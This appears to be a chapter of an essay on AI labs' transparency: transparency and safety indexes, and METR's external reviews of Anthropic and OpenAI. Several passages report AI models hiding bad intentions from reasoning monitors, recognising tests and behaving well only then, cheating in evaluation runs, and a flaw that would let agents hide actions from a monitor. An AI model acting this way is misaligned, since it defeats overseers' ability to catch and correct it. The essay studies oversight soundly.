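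Outsiders have trouble telling a lab's good reasons for withholding research from its bad ones, because in either case they see only that no paper was published. The essay quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extinction risks. Leo Gao, who also worked there, thought OpenAI published most of its research on such risks, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. The essay also cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to release work that might help competitors or show its Gemini models in a bad light.

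Confidential audits like those Brundage and colleagues propose are one way around this, and the essay suggests using them to certify whether a lab shares the safety research it should. Confidential access reduces C in the inequality, because neither rivals nor attackers see the details. It also addresses Dye's problem, because the auditor can tell the public whether results exist. A lab that still refuses to let an auditor in has lost most of its respectable reasons, and customers could fairly assume the worst, much as Grossman's buyers do when a box has no label.

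## Published scores and rankings of labs

Watchdogs cannot make a lab publish anything, but they can make its silence more noticeable. In the five-lab example, trusting customers rated every silent lab at 50 because nothing prompted them to think worse of it. Suppose a research group sends all five labs the same questions, gives a point for each adequate answer and nothing for a blank, and publishes the totals side by side. Customers who would never have noticed a gap in a system card now see that one lab scored 14 and another 95, and so do journalists and people choosing an employer.

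A score like this gives a lab a point for disclosing a figure, whether the figure is embarrassing or flattering. Even the worst lab therefore has something to gain by publishing, which it would not if customers looked only at quality.

### How the Transparency Index works

The longest-running ranking of this kind is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products can run. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the index in October 2023 and published further editions in May 2024 and December 2025. The third edition is the latest, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, still treated it as current in October 2026.

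*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy; 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 concern how people use the model and how the company polices that use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what counts as an adequate answer, and an example.

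The team took the original indicators from research on AI transparency and used them unchanged in 2023 and 2024. It rewrote most of them for 2025, and outside researchers and the index's advisory board reviewed the new set. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new.

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model that addressed each indicator. Seven did. The team wrote reports for six more companies that it thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, using only what those companies had already published. An AI agent searched the same sources. On average, for each company, it found material that people had missed on 13 indicators and overlooked material that people had found on 8.

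Two team members then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

The team then sent every company its draft scores and the reasons for them, even if the company had refused to take part. Companies had a week to send a first reply, and many then exchanged emails or met with the team. On average they corrected, clarified or added to about 19 answers and gained nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The right of reply thus gives companies a chance to raise their scores by publishing more.

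### The scores

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Scores in the first edition ranged from 12 to 54. In the latest edition they ranged from 14 to 95, so the gap between the most and least open companies almost doubled.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 Labs scored 66. None of these three companies trains frontier models. Anthropic came fourth with 46, followed by Google with 41, OpenAI with 35 and Meta with 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

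The five frontier labs averaged 33 points and the other eight companies 45. Three of those eight had the highest scores, and the remaining five averaged only 26, so the gap doesn't show that companies outside the frontier are generally more open. The top three all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risk and so asks for more information than a consumer would.

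The frontier labs lost the most points on disclosing what goes into a model. IBM earned all 34 points there, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most 3 each. Wan and colleagues blame the low scores on copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data, and on the belief that computing power is a competitive advantage.

Many of the indicators have little to do with safety. Ten deal with a model's risks and the safeguards against them, and the order on these is rather different. IBM still leads with 9 points, but Anthropic and OpenAI have 7 each, ahead of AI21 Labs with 6 and Writer with 4. Google has 3, Meta 1 and xAI none. A buyer interested only in safety would therefore get the wrong impression of Writer and OpenAI from their totals. The ten indicators also separate the frontier labs much more sharply than the totals do.

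### Grading safety itself

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do about safety as well as what they publish. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades against a fixed standard rather than relative to each other's results.

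The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Companies also lose marks in this index for not answering its survey, since answering is one of the indicators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. But the experts did not always treat missing evidence the same way. On accountability, some found too little evidence to judge DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

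SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk, mainly from their published safety frameworks. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and no company rated above "weak". Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. SaferAI has since revised the ratings, most recently in July 2026.

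| Lab | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | 33% |
| Google | 41 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | 22% |
| xAI | 14 | F | 18% |

All three rankings put Anthropic first and xAI last among the frontier labs, but they differ on the order in between. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took the indicators and some of the evidence for its safety frameworks section from SaferAI, although its own experts did the scoring.

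In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. On that measure, most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything, even if the low marks across the board partly reflect unrealistic standards.

### How the labs responded

The Transparency Index was always meant to change how companies behave. When the first scores came out, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped they would motivate companies to improve.

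Fourteen companies wrote reports for the second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and on average each made new information public on 16.6 indicators. Every company scored in both the first and second editions published something new. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training, and others explained how they enforced their rules for users. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 points to 66, and Amazon's from 12 to 39.

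The 2025 edition prompted some companies to disclose how they stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which matters more for safety. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration certain security measures had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. In 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the index described their measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of the difference to new disclosures made for the index. Anthropic and Google were among the 8, although both had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

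But companies have become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere were among those that declined. One company said it wasn't an AI developer, another said such transparency did not suit a firm selling to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

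Labs that engage may also use their answers to defend withholding information. Anthropic wrote no report in 2025 but corresponded with the team at length, and said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google said it did not disclose the information for 30 indicators and gave specific reasons for some, such as that computing figures combined with other details could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. Such answers earn no points, but they at least confirm that the lab has considered the question and chosen not to disclose the information.

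Labs' responses to the AI Safety Index have been mixed as well. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a December 2025 Fortune article, covered the previous edition under a headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the worst. By the next edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework and reporting more tests. xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, and DeepSeek from a D to an F. The law may also have contributed to Meta's improvement, since the institute that publishes the index notes that several labs updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

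The four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

### Evidence from other rankings

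The AI indexes are not enough to establish whether publishing a score changes a company's behavior, because nobody knows what the labs would have done without them. Two studies of other ratings offer better evidence because they compare companies that received bad publicity with companies that did not.

In February 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph of their face. The audit named the three vendors whose products it tested, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

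In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again, and they published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Vendor | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
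| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named vendors released new versions within seven months, and their worst error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos had error rates near the named vendors' original rates.

This is encouraging, but the study covered only five companies and had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos. Those two may have been improving quickly from an even worse position, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The named vendors may also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. Exposure does not always bring agreement either, as Amazon publicly disputed the researchers' method after they named the company.

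The second study, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), has a larger sample. It examines the environmental ratings that the agency KLD sold to socially responsible investors. KLD covered about 650 American companies in 2000, some 1,100 from 2001 and about 3,000 from 2003. Many companies were therefore first rated because KLD had widened its coverage, not because of anything they had done. Chatterji and Toffel followed several hundred firms and compared their emissions of toxic chemicals, which American law requires industrial plants to report.

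Firms with a poor first rating later improved more than other firms. The difference came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and those that still had cheap ways to cut pollution. The ratings may not have caused all of it, because a company rated after an unusually bad year will often do better the next year anyway. But that would not obviously explain why the effect was stronger in regulated industries.

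Both studies suggest that companies respond most to a bad score when they can fix the problem at little expense. A vendor can retrain face software on more varied photographs and sell a better product. Similarly, in the Transparency Index, companies earn 69% of the available points on their rules for users, which they have to write anyway, but only 15% on the properties of their training data, where disclosure could help someone sue them.

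In the studies, researchers could measure error rates and chemical emissions without taking the company's word for it. No comparable figure exists for how dangerous a frontier model is, so a lab can respond to a poor safety score on an AI index by writing a better document.

### Objections to the scores

That possibility is the most damaging objection, and the Transparency Index provides some evidence for it. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as companies whose reports the Index team wrote. IBM followed the format of the team's examples in almost every answer. A company that rents its computers can earn a point for energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's score of 95 shows that it answered nearly every question, but is little evidence of whether its models are safe. Chaudhury found that only about a fifth of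 labs' claims were reproducible from public material, which suggests that even full answers may be hard to check.

Wan and colleagues reply partly by making the questions harder. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". Now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. It must also publish a test's code and prompts to earn a point for reproducibility. Only AI21 Labs and IBM did so for tests of capability, and only IBM for tests of risk.

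Six of the indicators depend on something anyone can see, such as whether a company has released its code or a log of changes to its model. Companies that wrote their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of these six points, and the others 3.5. The report writers therefore seem to be more open, but the gap is much smaller than on the full index, which suggests that a good part of the difference there comes from filling in the form well.

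The AI Safety Index tries to avoid the problem by grading substance. Its experts gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. However, the institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that ratings also assess a framework on a single date. A lab can therefore quietly weaken its policy without affecting its score until the next edition.

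Critics can also object that the weights are a matter of taste. The Transparency Index gives water used in training the same weight as the results of safety tests. The index's best defence is that it publishes every indicator, score and reason, so readers who disagree can add up the points differently, as with the ten safety indicators above. Other researchers can also reuse parts of it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied 24 of the indicators to 41 language model releases.

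The Future of Life Institute sets no weights within each area and lets experts emphasise whatever they think most important. It concedes that this makes the grades less consistent, and it keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the result. Averaging seven experts' grades reduces the inconsistency slightly, but a difference as small as the one between OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 probably means very little.

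The last objection is that the Transparency Index has hardly worked, because its average score fell by 17 points in 2025 and is now close to where it began. The index's makers answer that the comparison is unfair because the questions were harder, the list of companies had changed and fewer companies had written their own reports. In *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Stanford HAI asks readers to keep the new criteria in mind.

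Harder questions are only part of the explanation, because Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding facts they had once published. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta gave the number of chips it had used for one model, but only the type of chip and total hours for the next.

Six companies have appeared in all three editions, and their average rose from 36 points in 2023 to 43 in 2025, even though the questions became harder. All of that gain came from AI21 Labs and Amazon. The other four, the frontier labs Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 44.5 points in 2023, almost 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic gained 10 points and Google gained 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23.

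Wan and colleagues think the large labs want to avoid an especially low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. That fits the scores of all the frontier labs except xAI, which seems able to tolerate last place. The labs are most secretive about training data. The team expects improvement there to come from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used.

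## Outside evaluators who publish what they find

An index can score companies only on what they publish or tell its compilers. An evaluator with access to a lab can read the evidence behind a safety claim and tell everyone else whether it supports the claim. Labs have a reason to allow this, because customers and officials are more likely to believe a good result from an outsider. But the evaluator may also find something the lab would have preferred to keep quiet.

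METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has published enough about the process to show where the pressure to be open about safety comes from and where it fails.

### How a review works

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety policy (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not negligible chance that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, would contribute to a later catastrophe.

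METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft of the report on 20 August 2025, under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic had marked the passages it planned to redact. METR asked questions in a shared chat channel and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm.

One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the models during training for writing down bad intentions in their reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model that learns to leave out its bad intentions is harder to catch. Anthropic first said that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

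METR's other checks were more limited. It wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who had not seen them, but by publication it had interviewed only one such employee, whose account was broadly consistent. It also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power went into each model.

METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would make METR reject the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the pilot review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the version METR published on 28 October had 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

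Much of the pressure therefore acts before the public sees anything. The lab knows that an unanswered objection will appear in print, and it can often resolve one with little effort by rewriting a paragraph or supplying missing evidence. But readers then get a milder review than the lab did. In 2026 METR began publishing two versions of its review, one assessing the report as Anthropic first sent it and one taking account of changes, and it advised readers to use the first.

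### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR accepted the pilot report's conclusion and found most of the evidence clear. Its main worry was that a model might hide a bad motive by something like instinct, without spelling it out in its reasoning. A model might also recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well only then.

METR raised both worries again in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR knew of several kinds of bad behaviour, none severe, that made it suspect the tests had missed others. For example, when it measured the models' abilities, it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in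 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it did not use identical methods for both.

METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none believed it could, but its system card for the model disclosed that three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, and that they changed their answers only after the company contacted them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

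Anthropic had sent the report on 11 February. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic's revised version of 3 March fixed two significant and six minor issues. One concerned the argument that dangerous goals would arise mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR had pointed out that earlier stages could produce them too. The revision left the two main objections unanswered, probably because answering them would have required new experiments.

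In May METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of the company's junior researchers, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy for the model, and the argument rested mainly on the same 16-person survey.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest answer staff could give to the crucial question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen such answers would fit a risk of 1% or of 49%. Anthropic also told staff at the top of the survey that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and put the crucial question in a table about abilities it did not expect to see soon. METR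 thought it plausible that this framing led staff to understate what the model could do. One of the five people Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question, so the company's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR also disputed the reasoning. It argued that ruling out full automation was not enough, because an AI that ran all the experiments could speed up progress enough to be dangerous even if people still chose the direction of research.

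METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because, months after Opus 4.6 was released, nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a key field of research. Readers told only that METR agreed would not have known that its agreement owed little to Anthropic's argument.

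### What changed in the next report

Anthropic was more candid about evaluation awareness in its next risk report, published in August 2026. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company acknowledged its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed, which would make good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence. METR had pressed this point twice, but other researchers had also raised it, and OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, so METR deserves only part of the credit.

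Anthropic's treatment of its models' written reasoning looks less favorable. In 2025 METR recommended that the company avoid unnecessary training pressure on this reasoning. Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a heading on how much of the reasoning Anthropic had exposed to grading pressure. The company had become more open about the practice than at the start of the pilot, but it had not avoided it.

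Anthropic also began to publish numbers on the speed of its progress. In May METR had recommended that the company report leading indicators, such as trends in how efficiently it trains models. By the autumn, Anthropic had estimated in the system cards for two new models that progress had sped up at least 1.5-fold and then 1.7-fold. It had been monitoring its pace privately since at least February, so it may have intended to publish the figures anyway.

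METR's review of the section on misalignment followed on 20 October. Its best guess was again that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

The evidence Anthropic withheld mattered more this time than before. In 2025 METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance. In March 2026 it reviewed five more, four of which Anthropic justified as protecting intellectual property, and found that disclosing them would have done the company some harm without telling the public much about the risk. But in October, examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.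 People who read only the risk report would have been too optimistic, and would have needed METR to point this out.

### The acceleration study

On 5 November METR issued two reports on Anthropic. One reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. For the other, METR spent about 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and made its own estimate instead of assessing an argument written by the lab.

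Anthropic gave METR extensive access, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI.

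METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's latest system card because it also included models the company had not yet released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. METR could still state what access it had received, that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

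Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, answered the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that a detailed account of what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under its safety policy.

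His argument about helping competitors speed up is reasonable, and this is one of the few cases in which secrecy may reduce risk. The argument also suits a company that was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

Others quickly used the finding. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Mowshowitz thought the redactions went too far but preferred a redacted report to none, and he backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. An evaluator's report can therefore have effects even when the lab has removed the details, because it gives people with more power something specific to ask for.

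### Four labs at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four of the five frontier labs; xAI did not take part. It assessed the AI agents that the companies used internally from 16 February to 16 March, so it was not tied to any product release.

METR examined whether such agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them, looking at the agents' means, possible motives and opportunities. It tested internal models, could read their reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents.

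According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report. It could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but it had no editorial control. In METR's separate reviews of Anthropic the same spring, the company could veto publication. METR described the veto as a feature of the pilot stage and wanted to limit labs to redactions in future.

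A joint report has two other advantages for an evaluator: no lab suffers for being the only one to agree to inspection, a risk that otherwise makes each lab wait for the others, and a lab that stays out is easy to notice. But the most specific findings go into the private reports, where customers and rivals cannot use them to compare the companies.

### How much advice a lab takes

The number of recommendations a lab adopts is a rough measure of an evaluator's influence. The best example is gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. Because anyone can download such a model and retrain it for harmful purposes, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might before the release, to see whether it would reach the "High" level of danger in biology or hacking defined in its Preparedness Framework. The company concluded that it did not.

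OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, but nobody asked METR whether OpenAI should release the model. Recommendations had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, bear on catastrophic risk, and be achievable within 14 business days.

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and reported acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR (2025) had made 17 of them. OpenAI counted 9 of METR's as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to 8:

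| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones made | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The difference of one may be the remaining urgent request, which METR rated as partly addressed.

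Several of the changes improved the evidence. A test called ProtocolQA measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the expert standard on the company's three other biology tests, so whether a new model counted as High could depend on ProtocolQA. METR asked for further checks on the test. OpenAI then reran all its models on a corrected version, because the old one had overestimated their performance. It also trained the new model on procedures containing deliberate errors to simulate a stronger attacker.

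OpenAI explained to METR why it had declined the other recommendations, which the OpenAI model card lists in an appendix. Its answer to the most consequential one, a request for clear criteria for rating a model as High, is public. OpenAI said it decides through a holistic process that weighs test results, possible threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal what they were or how it had chosen them. METR suggested that labs could at least show such thresholds to outside reviewers before testing begins.

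So OpenAI took most of the urgent advice on how to run its experiments, which made its conclusion more credible, but remained free to decide what the results meant. This is a single review, and the 14-day limit had already excluded anything slow or expensive, so the acceptance rate of about half probably overstates how much evaluators can influence a lab.

### A fuller kind of audit

In METR's reviews of risk reports, the lab writes the argument and the evaluator assesses it. In the gpt-oss review, the lab also chose the questions. Under the audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, auditors would instead define their own measures and criteria, and check the company against its published policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would also cover more risks, including misuse, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI,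 as well as misbehaving models.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at how the company manages risk. At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the proposal calls for research and trials to make them so.

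METR's pilot, which used a checklist and a single interview, looks like AAL-1. The acceleration study came closer to AAL-2 on one subject, because METR saw the underlying records and talked to about 15 people, though Anthropic put some topics off limits.

Two other parts of the proposal address weaknesses in METR's reviews. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if any of them failed. For example, a judgement that a model is safe because its abilities are limited would expire when a much stronger model arrived. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would also receive the unredacted report. That would have helped in November, when the public version lacked most of the key evidence.

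Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit body, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They worry that audits could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could supply such audits, so they have both experience of the idea and an interest in it. Until Illinois's requirement begins in 2028, Brundage's institute, AVERI, can only try to persuade labs to accept such audits.

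### Do evaluations help labs more than they restrain them?

Sceptics can make a good case that outside reviews serve as endorsements. In each of the four reviews from October 2025 to October 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion. A lab that publishes an outsider's agreement looks safer to customers and investors, and few of them will read the list of objections. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarised the October review in a heading as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low, and the second point is easier to remember.

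The reviews did not delay anything either. People had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks before METR's March review appeared, and for months before the one in May. Anthropic was also free to stop inviting reviewers, because its 2026 safety policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" public external review, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to METR's study, the company was advancing at twice its former speed. McCandlish cited that study as a good illustration of why Anthropic favours outside evaluators.

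Evaluation also mainly covers the labs that agree to it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement. The labs that cooperate therefore get the credit and most of the criticism, and a lab that wants neither can decline to cooperate.

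Defenders reply that evaluators should be judged on whether they give useful facts to people with the power to stop a lab, which evaluators themselves never had. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. Without METR, the public would not have learned that one of the 16 staff never directly answered the survey's crucial question, or that evidence missing from the August report suggested weaker monitoring.

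METR also gave reasons for its agreement, so readers can track how they change. In 2025 it relied largely on Anthropic's evidence, in May 2026 on evidence from outside the report, and by October mainly on the limits of what the models could do. Those limits are the support most likely to disappear, and METR would be unlikely to reveal that it relied on them if it only wanted to please the lab.

METR's reviews have corrected errors and exposed weak arguments, as their defenders say, but the sceptics are right that no review has yet made Anthropic change a decision about releasing or building a model. Neither side can know how a lab would treat a review that rejected its conclusion. Up to May 2026 Anthropic could have vetoed such a review. But it had allowed METR to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared and could reasonably have assumed that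 it was unfavourable.

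## Who sets the evaluators' terms

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic invited it. AI evaluators have no legal right to see a lab's records, as bank examiners do with a bank's. The lab can therefore set conditions, and an evaluator who finds them too strict has to accept limited information or get none. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Evaluators spent the next two months finding out what the promised access included.

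### How a lab can influence an evaluator

A lab can influence an evaluator by setting the scope of its work, without asking it to change a finding. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, it could recommend better tests, but OpenAI had not asked it whether to release the model.

The lab also decides what the evaluator can see and whom it can talk to. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their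 actions from the monitor. Limited access can therefore be useful, although nobody can tell what the researchers missed.

Payment is a less visible form of influence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A client doesn't have to tie the fee to the result, because the auditor knows the client will decide on the next contract.

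The lab controls what everyone else learns by redacting information. After the summer exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers knew that OpenAI might have removed something but not whether it had.

Evaluators also usually hope to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators understand their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody spells it out. METR and Redwood were unusually frank about this, acknowledging that when they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face breach, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

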